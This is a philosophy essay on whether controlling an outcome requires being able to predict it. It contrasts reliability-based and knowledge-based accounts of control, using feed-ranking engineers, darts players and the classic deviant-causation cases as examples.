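# Whether controlling an outcome requires being able to predict it

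## The question and the distinctions it needs

In the philosophy of action, to control an outcome is to bring it about through one's own doing and not by accident. Philosophers use this notion to explain intentional action, free will and blameworthiness, but for a long time most of them left it undefined. Shepherd (2013), in *The contours of control*, complained that there was no general account of control, only passing descriptions of special kinds such as managerial, attentional or executive control. There are now several accounts, and they differ on whether an agent who controls an outcome must know beforehand that her action will bring it about.

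The disagreement matters most for people who get results without forecasts. Take a team of engineers at a social media company who work on the feed, the stream of posts that a user sees on opening the app. Software puts the posts in order. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, describe the core of such software as, typically, a weighted sum. For each post the system estimates how likely this particular user is to click on it, to like it and so on, and it combines the estimates into a score:

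score = w₁ × p(click) + w₂ × p(like) + …

The engineers often add hundreds of further terms and adjustments to that. They raise one weight, lower another, or add a term that ranks clickbait lower on the page. They cannot predict which changes will help, so they try each one and measure the result.

Their yardstick is a metric, the measured quantity by which they judge a change, such as time spent in the app or the number of return visits. To read it they run an A/B test, an experiment that gives the changed version to randomly chosen users and compares them with users of the old version. The estimated effect of the change is the average of the metric among users with the new version minus the average among users with the old. If the metric rises, the change stays; if it doesn't, the engineers undo the change and try another. The test supplies them with feedback, which is information about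 the result of an act that an agent uses to choose the next act. (Experimenters also call the old version "the control". That is a different use of the word.)

After a year of this, the metric is well above where it started. Companies report gains from better ranking. In *2026* (2026), Meta, the owner of Facebook, credits improvements to its feed and video ranking with increasing views of posts at the end of 2025. It is also common for engineers not to know in advance which ideas will work. In *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests*, Kohavi and Longbotham (2023) include among the basic tenets of such testing that "we are poor at assessing the value of ideas".

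Does the team control the rise? Here is an argument that it does not.

1. An agent controls an outcome only if she can predict that what she does will bring it about.
2. These engineers cannot predict what each change will do.
3. So these engineers do not control the outcome.

Line 2 is a claim about engineers, which experience with tests can support or undermine. Line 1 is the philosophical claim that prediction is necessary for control, and most of the dispute is about it. It is much weaker than the claim that prediction is sufficient for control, which is false. Anyone with an almanac can predict tomorrow's sunrise to the minute, but no one controls it. In *Putting the Luck Back Into Moral Luck*, Levy (2019) mentions the rising sun as an event that is out of our control but not a matter of luck. Prediction is not sufficient even when the person who predicts the event also causes it. Levy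 imagines a driver who speeds recklessly down a high street on the morning of a parade and hits someone. That result is to be expected from such driving, but Levy writes that she did not control the fact that she hit someone.

### Two views of control

Both sides can agree that control excludes accident. In *Intentional action and knowledge-centered theories of control*, Carter and Shepherd (2023) describe the common view that intentional action is not accidental because it involves control, and then ask how control rules out accident. One answer is that the agent would succeed again, and the other is that she knew what she was doing.

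On the reliability account, an agent controls an outcome to the degree that she would succeed in bringing it about, as intended, across a suitable range of circumstances. Shepherd (2021) defends a view of this kind in *The Shape of Agency*. He starts by observing that when someone does something that looks lucky, we wonder whether she could do it again, and if she can do it repeatedly, we stop calling it luck. The agent does need a plan, meaning a mental state that represents a goal and the means to it and guides her behaviour. But she can have a plan without predicting that it, or any given part of it, will work. On this account, the engineers' control over the metric depends on how often they would end up with a higher one if the year had gone differently, for example with other users or a different batch of ideas to try. If they nearly always would, they have a great deal of control over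 whether the metric rises, however badly they guess about single changes.

Line 1 of the argument is the foresight requirement, that an agent controls an outcome only if she knows or can predict that her action will bring it about. Hill, in *What's Luck Got to Do with the Luck Pincer?*, quotes a definition of direct control from Levy that includes this requirement. The agent must be able to bring the event about through a basic action that she knows is highly likely, though not necessarily certain, to bring it about. A basic action is one she does without doing it by means of something else, such as moving a finger. The requirement is attractive because it seems generous to say that a guest who flicks an unmarked switch controlled the porch light, when she had no idea the switch would turn it on. An engineer who tries a new weight to see what happens seems to be in much the same position.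 Defenders of the requirement can accept that it sets a high bar. Levy argues in *Hard Luck* that agents rarely satisfy the epistemic conditions on control, which concern what they know.

### What there is to predict

"Prediction" has so far covered several different things, and the engineers are not equally ignorant of all of them.

A step prediction is a forecast of what one particular change or act will do. Under line 2, the team has no such forecasts. The ranking software estimates how likely each user is to click on each post, but knowing that a certain user will probably click on a certain video is not enough to predict what will happen to return visits if clicks count for more in the ranking of everybody's posts. Cunningham and colleagues report that platforms would like to know which weights maximise long-term retention, but that there is no consensus on how to find out. Experiments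 have to be large and long, so a company can explore only a small part of the possible settings. Estimates from ordinary usage data are more precise, but they are biased by unobserved differences between users, and this bias is hard to remove.

Line 2 also does not make the timing clear. Before the test, the engineer cannot say what the change will do. She decides whether to give it to everyone only after the test, when she has good evidence about its effects. A defender of the foresight requirement could therefore still say that the team controls what it launches, even if it does not control what it discovers.

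A result prediction is a forecast that the whole course of action will reach its goal, whatever the individual steps do. The engineers may well be able to make one. If every past year of testing has ended with a higher metric, they have some reason to expect the same this year, even if they have no idea which changes will raise it. The three-line argument has a gap here, because "what she does" in line 1 could refer to a single change or to the year's work of trying, measuring and keeping changes. If it refers to the year's work, then ignorance about each change does not show that the engineers fail the test, and the conclusion doesn't follow. To close the gap, someone would have to show either that controlling a result requires foreseeing every step towards it, or that people who cannot foresee the steps cannot foresee the result.

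The step prediction can also be right while the result prediction is wrong. Cunningham and colleagues report that YouTube once lowered the ranking of videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. After three weeks, watch time was down by 0.5 per cent, but after three months it had recovered and had risen relative to a comparison group. An engineer who correctly forecast the drop at three weeks and looked no further would have been wrong about the longer-term effect. So it matters which outcome the argument is about. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the metrics that inform a launch, typically over one or two weeks, from a team's goals over six to twelve months and from company-wide goals such as revenue or the number of daily users. A team could control its two-week metrics and have very little control over its longer-term goals or the company's.

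Somebody might also require an understanding of the mechanism, or why a change has its effect. This is a further requirement, because people often know that something works without knowing how, as most people who take aspirin for a headache do. Random assignment in an A/B test can likewise show engineers that a change raised the metric without showing why. But they cannot safely skip the test and rely on a pattern in the data. Kohavi and Longbotham give the example of Microsoft Office 365, whose users are less likely to leave if they see more error messages and crashes. Error messages therefore help predict who will stay, but Microsoft could not keep customers by causing more errors, because heavy use accounts for both the errors and the loyalty. The forecast relevant to control is of what will follow from one's own intervention, and a person can be very good at predicting events without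 being able to make that forecast.

That leaves side effects, the consequences of an act that are neither its goal nor a means to it. Kohavi and Longbotham describe a test at Microsoft's search engine Bing, where a team added extra links to advertisements. Revenue went up, as the team had hoped. Pages also loaded more slowly and measures of user engagement got worse, probably because the advertisements took up more room. The feature paid off without harming users only once the number of advertisements per page came down. Such surprises are common enough that Kohavi and Longbotham recommend computing hundreds of metrics for each experiment. If controlling a goal required foreseeing every side effect, hardly anyone would control anything, and line 1 does not require it. The reliability account also allows an agent to control a goal without controlling its side effects, since Shepherd holds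 that events which the agent's plan does not represent as furthering it are not under her control. So the Bing team could control the revenue without controlling the slowdown that came with it.

### Having control, exercising it, and merely causing something

Shepherd distinguishes having control from exercising it, and adds that an agent must have control in order to exercise it. A pianist asleep on a train has control over a keyboard that is nowhere near her, but she exercises that control only when she plays. The distinction affects what exactly we are asking about the engineers. Suppose the metric jumps one month because a rival's app has broken down. The team may have had plenty of control over the metric, in the sense that its method would have raised it, but this jump was not an exercise of that control. An A/B test helps to distinguish such a jump from one the team produced. The rival's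 breakdown also affects users with the old version, so it cannot by itself explain a difference between them and users with the new one.

Strictly speaking, such a difference supports only the claim that the change caused a rise, and control requires more than causation. Dennett (2019), in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, insists that the two are different and uses remote control and ballistic trajectories as examples. Someone who throws a ball causes its whole flight but can't affect it after letting go, whereas the operator of a radio-controlled aeroplane can keep correcting its course until it lands.

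Causing what one intends is also not enough for control. In a case Shepherd takes from the philosopher Alfred Mele, a man intends to knock over a glass to distract someone. The intention upsets him so much that his hand shakes and knocks over the glass. His intention caused the glass to fall, but he did not control its fall. One fair way to put the whole dispute is to ask whether the engineers, who also caused the result they wanted, resemble him. A defender of line 1 will say that they do, because they did not foresee how the result would come about either. An opponent will reply that a team that tests its changes can expect to find another improvement next year, whereas a shaking hand would seldom hit the glass again.

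That reply treats control as a matter of degree, which fits everyday experience. A driver on a dry road can keep her car within a few inches of where she wants it. In heavy rain she needs more margin, and on ice she may only be able to influence which side of the road she ends up on. It would be odd to name a temperature at which her control stops. The reliability account has degrees built in. The foresight requirement, with its "only if", looks more like a threshold, but its defenders can also allow for degrees, since a person can foresee a result with more or less confidence.

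If control comes in degrees, line 3 is ambiguous. It could mean that the engineers have no control over the rise, which is a surprising claim about people who set out to raise a number and raised it. Or it could mean that they have less control than a team that knew in advance what each change would do. The second reading is much easier to accept, since such a team could skip the failures and choose which improvement to make instead of taking whichever one turned up.

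## Control as reliable success in carrying out an intention

Anyone who says that the engineers have some control over their metric should be able to say how much. Shepherd measures an agent's control by her success rate, the share of a chosen set of circumstances in which she reaches her goal. Nearly all the difficulty lies in specifying what she has to be doing when she succeeds and which circumstances belong in the set.

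### Plans, and behaviour that matches them

For Shepherd, a mental state is a plan only if it sets out a goal and the means to it. It must also help to move the agent towards the goal, partly because of the means it sets out and not by accident. Finally, it must belong to the agent herself rather than to some part of her, such as the early stages of her visual system. Intentions are the standard case, and Shepherd leaves open whether desires, urges and emotions can play the same role.

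Plans have a structure, which Shepherd takes from the philosopher Myles Brand and writes as

⟨A, h, g⟩

Here A is a set of types of behaviour, h orders them by which depends on which, and g picks out the results that are the agent's goals. In a plan for shaving, A includes putting on the cream and drawing the razor over the skin, and h puts the cream first. Brand included g because two people can take the same steps in the same order for different ends. Suppose two cooks follow the same recipe, one to get a cake and the other to find out whether the recipe is any good. If the cake collapses, the first cook has failed, but the second has still found out what she wanted to know. An engineer testing a change may have both kinds of goal. If the test shows that the change lowered the metric, she has failed to raise the metric but has found out what the change does.

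An agent's behaviour can match her plan more or less closely, and in some respects but not others. A basketball player's plan might be to square up to the basket, find the rim, aim just beyond its front edge, follow through and score. She can do all of this except score, or score despite a clumsy throw. Failure can also come from the plan itself. Shepherd's young son planned to snatch a cherry sweet from his father's hand and eat it. The sweet was cola-flavoured, so even a perfect snatch would not have got him what he wanted.

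### Why a match is not enough

Frankie is a very bad baseball player who has never hit a home run. In practice, his coach sets the ball on a stand, and Frankie hits the stand more often than the ball. One day, after watching a film about believing in oneself, he shuts his eyes as the pitch comes in, intending to swing hard and hit a home run. He swings hard, and the ball lands just beyond the fence.

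The batter's intention caused the swing, and the result fit his plan perfectly, but the home run was a fluke. Shepherd points out that saying his intention did not cause it in the right way explains nothing if "the right way" just means "in a controlled way".

Shepherd looks instead at what would happen on other occasions. If Frankie had the same intention but the ball arrived one mile per hour faster or an inch lower, or his muscles were slightly more tired, he would almost never hit a home run. Frankie lacks flexible repeatability, the capacity to carry out a plan again and again, including when conditions become less favourable. Shepherd's earlier paper illustrates this capacity with Michael Jordan, who had flu during a game in the 1997 NBA finals, leaned on his teammates in the breaks, and still scored 38 points.

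This leads to the definition. An agent has control over a goal G, in a set of circumstances C, to the degree given by

control over G in C = circumstances in C in which she achieves G ÷ all circumstances in C

provided that the set is well selected and that, in every one of the circumstances, a plan that includes G plays a causal role in what she does. The second proviso keeps out good things that merely happen to her. If a gust of wind closes the door that I was hoping somebody would close, my success rate at closing doors does not go up.

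### How the degree of control depends on the goal

Shepherd illustrates the measure with Bill, who throws darts. Across 100 circumstances in which he intends to hit the bullseye, Bill hits it 11 times, lands within one inch of it 46 times, and lands within five inches 82 times. His degree of control is therefore 0.11, 0.46 or 0.82, depending on how close a dart has to be to count as a success. Whether Bill controls where his darts land has no yes-or-no answer, since he has little control over hitting the bullseye but a good deal over landing near it.

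Strictly, 0.46 measures how closely Bill carries out a plan to hit the bullseye. To measure his control over landing within an inch, we would need cases where that was his goal. He would probably throw much the same way, so the figure would be similar. But the difference matters for goals he does not have. If a third of his darts happen to land in the black sections of the board, this does not give him control over landing on black.

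A hundred throws also give only a rough estimate of Bill's success rate. If his true rate is 11 per cent, and one throw does not affect the next, most batches of a hundred will contain between 5 and 17 bullseyes. Shepherd counts a set of circumstances as large enough when adding more members no longer makes much difference to the result. The definition covers all the circumstances in the set, whether or not they ever occur, so a record of actual throws is only evidence of the agent's degree of control.

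The engineers' control varies with the goal in the same way. A team might end nearly every year with a higher metric, reach a two per cent rise only in good years, and hardly ever hit the exact figure in its annual plan. It would then have a lot of control over whether the metric rises and much less over how much it rises.

### Who selects the circumstances

The degree of control also depends on which set of circumstances we choose, and a careless choice can make anyone appear to have a high degree of control. Suppose we include only circumstances exactly like the one in which Frankie hit his home run, down to the speed of the pitch and the arc of the bat. Then he succeeds every time, and his degree of control is 1.

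Shepherd's remedy is to select circumstances in roughly the way one would build an accurate causal model of the agent and her surroundings. Whoever selects them states what stays fixed, what varies, and perhaps how likely each variation is. This rules out the set that overstates Frankie's control, but it leaves many others. Torrey, an amateur, throws well in his own pub with his own darts, but much worse elsewhere because he gets distracted, whereas a professional does well almost anywhere. Shepherd does not think any one of these settings reveals Torrey's real degree of control. An agent might score 0.8 across one set, 0.7 across another and 0.26 across a third. Shepherd declines to average such figures because an average can hide why they differ.

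In her review *The Shape of Agency by Joshua Shepherd*, Pavese first objects to the wording of Shepherd's definition, which lists good selection of the set of circumstances among the conditions for having control. This implies that if a theorist selects the set badly, the agent has no control and, since Shepherd holds that agents must be capable of control, is not an agent at all. But whether someone controls a car does not depend on how well a philosopher chooses examples. Pavese instead starts with a well-selected set and defines an agent's control with respect to that set as the agent's success rate across it.

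The repair works, but whether someone counts as having control still depends on which set of circumstances is considered. This may be less damaging than it sounds, because the choice of set determines the question, not the answer. Whether Torrey would hit the triple twenty in an unfamiliar pub doesn't depend on what anyone chooses to ask about him. The dependence does become awkward when people need a single verdict, such as whether last night's winning throw was a fluke.

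For a single occasion, Shepherd says that whoever selects the set of circumstances must start from the actual ones and include everything about them that is causally relevant. His example is Tormund, who is anxious but well rested. Tormund does badly in a set that accounts only for his anxiety and well in one that accounts only for his rest. Neither set is right for judging what he does today, because each leaves out a relevant fact about him.

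In *APA Author meets critics for Joshua Shepherd, The Shape of Agency*, Frost, Paul and Shepherd (2021) disagree about whether this is enough. Frost suspects that people who build such models already rely on their sense of which cases are genuine actions and which are flukes. If so, the account cannot explain the difference. But the suspicion seems too strong for ordinary cases. A baseball coach can list what varies from one pitch to the next, such as speed, height and fatigue, and estimate how much each varies, without any view about which home runs were under control.

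### Reliable success by the wrong route

An agent can have control without exercising it, so Shepherd adds conditions for exercising it on a given occasion. The agent's behaviour must match her plan to a degree within her normal range for similar circumstances. The causal route from plan to behaviour must lead to such a match often enough, and the plan must be among the causes of the behaviour. Reaching the goal does not by itself show that someone exercised more control. In Shepherd's earlier paper, Becky wants the ball to drop through the basket without touching anything. One shot hits the back of the rim, bounces oddly and falls in. Another comes closer to what she intended but rolls out. Shepherd denies that she exercised more control over the first shot.

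These conditions are meant to exclude deviant causes, which produce the intended result in the wrong way, as when the shaking hand knocked over the glass. In the best-known example, from Donald Davidson, a climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger. The thought unnerves him so much that he loosens his hold. On Shepherd's account, the climber did not exercise control if such nerves would seldom make him let go. Asma (2023) argues in *From causation to conscious control* that Shepherd's proposal does not solve the problem because it does not distinguish actual control from mere causation.

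The objection is hardest to answer when a plan reliably causes the intended result in the wrong way. Suppose the climber's grip is so weak that any tremor will loosen it, and the thought of letting go always makes him tremble. His plan to let go would then loosen his grip every time. Paul, who raises this difficulty, thinks it matters whether the movement happens because the plan calls for it or because the plan upsets him.

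Shepherd accepts that easy successes can be exercises of control. In the book he imagines an angel balanced on the head of a pin, whose intentions produce entirely random movements. Any movement will make it fall, and its plan is just to fall. Shepherd holds that when it does, the causation is not deviant. In reply to Paul, he suggests that we imagine the nervous spiller as deviant because we compare him with someone who tips the glass in a particular, planned way. If the spiller's plan includes no particular way of tipping the glass, he cannot deviate from it in how he does so. And if the upsetting and the recommending features of a plan would produce the same behaviour however the circumstances varied, Shepherd sees no real difference between them.

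That answer is unsatisfying because the trembling climber seems to have lost control of his grip, even if he loses it predictably. John Bishop's account of control handles this case better. As Shepherd quotes him, Bishop requires the link from intention to behaviour to be sensitive, so that if the agent had intended something different, within a sufficiently wide range, her behaviour would have differed accordingly. If the climber had intended to lower the man gently, his hands would still have trembled, so by Bishop's standard he had no control.

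Shepherd objects to Bishop that someone could carry out one plan very reliably yet be unable to carry out any variation on it. Such a person seems to be in control as long as she sticks to her plan. Some people, for instance, can wiggle their ears in only one way. Shepherd agrees that sensitivity is important, and treats it as something that agents develop with skill. Kelley, in *A Control Theory of Action*, also combines a modal condition, which concerns possibilities beyond what actually happens, with conditions on the agent's aim and on what explains her movement. But Kelley does not require the explanation to be causal. For example, someone who aims to please God may please God just by having that aim.

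A dice example raises a similar problem without involving nerves. Mike will win twenty dollars if he throws anything except a double six, and he throws a seven. Shepherd puts Mike's chance of success at nearly 92 per cent, although with fair dice it is 35 in 36, or about 97 per cent. With either figure, Mike has a high degree of control over avoiding a double six under Shepherd's definition. The philosophers Alfred Mele and Paul Moser, who discuss the case, say that he has no control over it, and Asma agrees.

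Shepherd compares Mike with Nash, a basketball player who makes 92 per cent of his free throws. Nash can sometimes improve his chances by concentrating harder, but some chance of missing remains even after he has done everything he can. Shepherd sees no good reason to deny that Mike has control if we still credit Nash with it. Pavese replies with Alvin, who has to buy a ticket in his father-in-law's lottery and hopes to lose because he does not want the prize. He plans to lose, buys the ticket, and almost certainly loses, but few people would say that he controlled the result of the draw. Pavese grants that control does not require perfect reliability, but points out that this does not make high reliability sufficient.

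I agree with Pavese here, but a defender of reliability can answer her objection by asking how often the agent would succeed if she had the opposite goal. This is a fairly small change, and it brings the defender closer to Bishop. Nash could miss nearly every free throw if he wanted to. Mike would throw a double six only once in 36 attempts, and Alvin could not make himself win. The engineers would pass this test, since they could presumably lower the metric by keeping the harmful changes and undoing the useful ones.

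### Rare success

Frost's other main objection concerns people who succeed against the odds. The example comes from Shepherd's last school basketball game. With the clock running down, an opponent jumped with his back to the basket and flipped the ball up in something like panic. It spun around the rim and dropped in, and Shepherd's team lost. Shepherd says the boy did not score intentionally, because he could hardly ever have repeated the shot. Frost disagrees, and contrasts the boy with someone who buys a lottery ticket. The shot was clumsy and lucky, but the boy threw the ball towards the basket because he knew where it was and wanted to score.

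In Frost's second case, a man with late-stage Parkinson's disease wants to kill someone and fires wildly into a dark room where he hopes his victim is. He would probably miss on almost any other occasion. If he does kill the victim, Frost says, we will call it intentional murder.

In reply, Shepherd distinguishes control from intentional action. Control is a measure of reliability, and an action can be intentional with more or less of it. He still thinks the boy had too little control to make the basket intentionally, though other parts of what he did could be intentional. Carter and Shepherd similarly hold that even a good golfer who wants a hole in one and gets it does not get it intentionally. As for the murderer, Shepherd does not think our moral judgments should determine what counts as intentional. People may be fully responsible for things they did not, in his sense, do intentionally.

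Frost may well be right about intentional action, but his cases do not show that the boy or the gunman had much control. The gunman seems to have murdered his victim intentionally while having very little control over whether he hit him. The cases count against Shepherd's claim that intentional action requires a sufficient degree of control, but not against his way of measuring control.

Success is also rare in some activities. Asma cites a *Baseball America* figure that only 3.4 per cent of batted balls become home runs, so even an expert who is trying for one will usually fail. He still has more control over hitting home runs than Frankie does, because his success rate is higher, and he may have a great deal of control over his swing. In Shepherd's view, an agent can sometimes do no more than put herself in a position to succeed. If her successes and failures come about by the same causal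 route, the successes are not deviant, although each involves luck.

### Skill and knowledge

Shepherd defines both control and skill without mentioning knowledge. On his account, a person is skilled at an activity if she succeeds often enough by that activity's own standards, and her successes are due to her control and her ability to plan well. He includes planning because control alone can be useless. He describes a basketball player, Fish, who can carry out nearly any move he plans, but whose plans seldom help his team. His coaches would do better to pick a slightly less precise player who understands the game.

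Shepherd accepts that knowledge is often critical to skill, but denies that it is always necessary. Surgeons need to know how the body works and how it fails, and chess players need to know a lot about chess. But an animal that meets an intruder in its burrow for the first time might perceive a threat, lower its brow and flare its nostrils without any beliefs about how to defend a burrow. If such behaviour reliably drives intruders away, Shepherd says, the animal is skilled at defending its burrow. A false belief can even help. Harriet, a high jumper, always sees the bar as higher than it is, so she jumps harder than she would if she saw its true height, and clears it more often.

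Pavese thinks that this leaves out what is distinctive about skilled agents, their ability to cope with new situations. She cites research in which people who know how to use a familiar tool have to do the same job with an unfamiliar one, such as turning a screw with a coin. According to the leading theories, those who succeed draw on general knowledge of what tools do, such as that any suitable blade will turn a screw. A machine could be highly reliable without being able to do this. Pavese says that Shepherd could include unfamiliar tools in the set of circumstances, but he still wouldn't have explained why skilled people succeed with them.

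She is right that a success rate explains nothing by itself, but this is compatible with Shepherd's claim. Knowledge may usually be why people succeed across a wide range of circumstances, and someone who lacks it will often succeed less in unusual ones. It does not follow that an agent who reaches the same rate by another means has less control.

### What an observer can predict

Reliable success also makes results predictable to other people. Suppose an agent achieves her goal in nine out of ten of a well-selected set of circumstances. An observer knows her goal and has a long enough record of her attempts to estimate that rate. He also knows that today's circumstances belong to the set, and has no further information that would make success today more or less likely than usual. He should then be about 90 per cent confident that she will succeed, even if he doesn't know how she does it.

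Mele and Moser make something like this a condition of intentional action. Shepherd reports that they require that someone who has the agent's accurate evidence and knows her skill could reasonably predict that her approach to the task will work. Shepherd regards this as another way of assessing her success rate.

As with the sunrise, being able to predict an outcome does not imply having control over it. Bill hits the bullseye 11 times in 100, so an observer can predict with 89 per cent confidence that his next dart will miss. If he hit it half the time, he would have more control, but his next throw would be harder to predict. Control and the predictability of success go together only when the success rate is high.

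The definition doesn't require the agent to make the prediction herself. Shepherd's sprinter Dan reliably runs 100 metres in under ten seconds, but he doesn't know how fast he is because his coach never tells him his times. His training partner Dave has the same technique and the same beliefs about sprinting, but cannot break ten seconds. Shepherd uses the pair to argue that differences in belief don't explain the difference in what they can do. The example also shows that an observer can sometimes predict an agent's success when the agent can't. If Dan set out to run under ten seconds, he would nearly always succeed, and his coach, who knows his times, could predict this.

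An agent who expects to fail is a harder case. Suppose a nurse finds a vein at the first attempt nine times in ten. She remembers her misses much better than her successes, and each time she thinks she will probably miss. A colleague who has kept count would predict her results better than she does. By the success-rate measure she has a lot of control, and her expectations seem to make no difference to that.

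But the nurse may not meet the condition that a plan guides her. Mele holds that a person intends to do something only if she does not believe that she probably won't do it. Shepherd finds this much more plausible than requiring her to believe that she will succeed, and suggests that it could apply to plans in general. If it does, the nurse does not strictly intend to find the vein, and at most intends to try. I think Mele's condition is too strict, since she chooses the site and angles the needle precisely in order to find the vein. Even if Mele is right, she is disqualified because she falsely believes that she will probably fail. A nurse with no opinion about her chances would satisfy his condition without predicting anything.

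A defender of the foresight requirement could point out that the agent need only know the result or be *able* to predict it, which the nurse could do by looking up her record. In practice, most people who succeed reliably have seen themselves succeed and can expect to succeed again, so the two views will often attribute control to the same people. They differ when the agent, like Dan, has no access to his record, or when the requirement includes predicting each step.

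Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, has used chess to show that someone can predict a result without predicting the steps that lead to it. A weak player facing a much stronger one can be confident that she will win, but he cannot predict her moves. If he could, he could play as well as she does. She cannot list her moves in advance either, because they will depend on his. She is likely to win because she can find a good reply to whatever he does, which is another example of flexible repeatability. The Elo system, the usual way of rating chess players, calculates expected scores from the two players' ratings alone. Someone rated 400 points above her opponent has an expected score of about 0.91 per game, counting a win as one and a draw as a half.

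## The view that control requires knowledge

Dan, the sprinter who never learns his times, has a high success rate without knowing it. Someone who thinks his control is incomplete could mean that he needed to know beforehand what his running would achieve, or that he needed to know, while running, that he was running a race in under ten seconds. Philosophers have defended both kinds of requirement, mostly in separate debates, and a person can meet one without the other. A man who sets a mousetrap at bedtime may know that it will catch the mouse that comes every night, but be asleep when it does. A woman halfway through baking a cake knows that she is baking one, although a power cut could still ruin it.

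### Knowing what an action will bring about

The requirement about the future comes from the fifth chapter of Levy's *Hard Luck*, which argues that hardly anyone meets the conditions for blame. The argument depends on a demanding view of control. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Luck* summarises it, an agent controls an event if and only if she can perform a basic action that she knows would bring the event about, and she knows how it would do so. The encyclopedia's fuller version includes basic actions that she could refrain from, because people also control events by holding still. The condition is for having control, so an agent can meet it without exercising that control.

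Levy adds a knowledge requirement to a simpler idea, on which an agent controls an event if she can produce it and can prevent it. On the simpler idea, anyone who can turn a dial controls whether a bank's safe opens, because some series of turns would open it. But she doesn't know which turns to make, so the ability is of no use to her. Besedin, a philosopher in Moscow, observes that Levy builds this knowledge into control itself and considers what is available to the agent from her own point of view, so it would not help the sprinter that his coach knows his times.

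Levy has also defended a role for awareness against the philosopher George Sher, who collects cases of people doing harm without realising it. A mother, distracted by her children's account of some trouble, forgets that she has left the dog in a hot car. A ferry pilot's mind wanders, and his boat runs onto the rocks. Most of us would blame these people. Since Sher also accepts that people are responsible only for what they control, he concludes that control does not require awareness. He proposes that the mother controls what she does if the beliefs, desires and attitudes that make her who she is, including unconscious ones, explain why she failed to see that she was doing wrong.

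Levy replies that such an explanation shows only why she lacked control. If the pilot drifted off because he is dreamy, his dreaminess explains why nobody was steering. Levy accepts that unconscious states guide much of what people do, but in those cases some representation, conscious or not, guides the action. When she forgot the dog, no representation of it guided her back to the car. He also accepts that control can be indirect, as when people deliberately train a habit and later act on it without thinking.

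Levy's other argument involves two women, Eileen and Eleanor, who both oppose racism and have worked to weaken the same slight automatic preference for white faces. Psychologists have found that overriding such a preference takes attention. One day Eileen, through no fault of her own, is too distracted or tired to override the preference, and her behaviour reflects it, while Eleanor's does not. Levy thinks Eileen was at the mercy of a response she rejects and did not choose.

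Levy has the stronger case in this dispute, but his arguments against Sher support a much weaker claim than his definition of control. The mother had no plan that concerned the dog, so the reliability account also implies that she did not control what happened to it. A sprinter who sets out to break ten seconds guides his running by that goal, so showing that people lack control over what never enters their minds does not show that he lacks control over whether he succeeds. The safe example does not help decide between the two views either, because someone who does not know the combination will almost never open it and so lacks control on the reliability account too. Ignorance usually lowers an agent's success rate, which is one reason the foresight requirement seems so plausible.

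The part of Levy's condition about knowing *how* is easier to refute. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a driver who knows that turning the steering wheel left will take her round an obstacle, but believes that a magical dwarf moves the car whenever she turns the wheel. She turns it competently and avoids the obstacle. It would be strange to deny that she controlled the car just because she is wrong about how steering works. Few drivers could explain their car's steering in much detail.

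Perhaps "how" refers to the means and not the mechanism. The driver does know that she will avoid the obstacle by turning the wheel. But then the clause requires hardly anything beyond knowing which action to perform. A more promising defence is that people with false ideas about a mechanism succeed in a narrower range of circumstances. If the steering grew heavy, the driver might try to appease the dwarf instead of taking the car to a garage. This suggests that knowing how cars work improves control, but it doesn't show that a driver on an ordinary day has no control without that knowledge.

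If we drop the "how", what remains is a coherent requirement, and it matches the definition of direct control that Hill quotes from Levy.

Even this requirement can be too strong, depending on what counts as a basic action. Kearl (2023), in *What we know when we act*, describes Billy, a competent cyclist. Cyclists typically begin a right turn by steering left. Billy sincerely says that they begin by steering right, then gets on his bicycle and turns right by first steering left, without noticing the discrepancy. If the basic action is moving the handlebars, Billy has a false belief about which basic action will turn the bicycle. A defender of the requirement can answer that turning right is itself a basic action for a practised cyclist, and that Billy knows he will turn right if he sets out to. This is a fair answer, but it implies that the more skilled people are, the less they need to know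 about what their bodies are doing.

*Separating Action and Knowledge* (Kelley 2024) describes a case that is harder for this view to accommodate. Someone tries to solve a Rubik's cube for the first time, within a time limit, and has no reason to think she will manage it. She turns out to have a talent for it and solves the cube in time, a little clumsily, but by skill rather than luck. Before she started, she did not know of anything she could do that would solve the cube in time, so Levy would have to say that the result was not under her control.

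The result could still have depended on her skill even though she could not have counted on it and had no good reason to accept an even bet on it. A person needs the knowledge Levy asks for to choose an outcome in advance and rely on getting it. It is much less clear that ignorance takes away her control when it leaves her chances as good as before, as it does with the cube and the sprint.

### Knowing what one is doing

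Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) made the agent's knowledge of her present action central to the philosophy of action. As Kelley formulates Anscombe's claim, someone who is intentionally doing something knows, without observation, that she is doing it. A woman walking to the shop does not find out where she is going by watching her feet. Anscombe called this kind of knowledge "the cause of what it understands". She compared a man who shops from a list with a detective who follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective's list does not match the basket, the mistake is in the list, but if the shopper's list does not match it, the mistake is in what he did.

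Paul Grice argued in his lecture "Intention and Uncertainty" (1971) that intending to do something involves believing that one will do it. In his example, a man says he intends to go to a concert on Tuesday, then adds that he may be in prison by that evening. Grice thought the man should have said from the start that he intends to go if he is free. But wanting to go to a concert is not evidence that one will get there, so Grice also had to explain what entitles people to such beliefs.

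One answer, which Kearl summarises from Sarah Paul, is that agents infer what they are doing. An agent remembers what she decided to do and has background beliefs about how effective she usually is, and from these she can conclude that she is doing it. In effect, she makes a result prediction from her own record. Paul thinks this knowledge is useful to agents but isn't what makes their actions intentional.

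Anscombe's claim is in the present tense, and her followers disagree about whether it involves any prediction. *Knowledge, Practical Knowledge, and Intentional Action* (Shepherd and Carter, 2023) compares two of them. Michael Thompson holds that the agent's knowledge is about something still in progress, and that it would have been knowledge even if a hydrogen bomb had stopped her from finishing. Will Small holds that she must also know that if she succeeds, it will be no accident, and that if she fails, some accident will be responsible. An agent who meets Small's requirement can make a result prediction, on the assumption that nothing unusual gets in the way.

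Bob Beddor and Carlotta Pavese have turned this tradition into a theory of control. They first had to deal with an argument by Juan Piñeros Glasscock, which Pavese sets out in *Practical Knowledge First* (2022). In the argument, Hades orders Sisyphus to mop the floors with river water that is clean at noon but gets steadily dirtier, until by midnight he is only making the floors worse. Suppose that whenever he is intentionally cleaning, he knows that he is. Suppose also that knowledge needs a margin for error, so that what he knows at one moment must still be true in very similar situations, including his own a moment later. At noon he is intentionally cleaning, so he knows that he is. Given the margin for error, he must still be intentionally cleaning a moment later, so he knows that too. Repeating these steps leads to the false conclusion that he is intentionally cleaning at midnight.

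Beddor and Pavese avoid this by requiring only that Sisyphus know he is cleaning, not that he know he is doing it intentionally. His knowledge at noon then implies only that he is cleaning a moment later. It doesn't imply that he is still cleaning intentionally, so the chain of inferences stops there.

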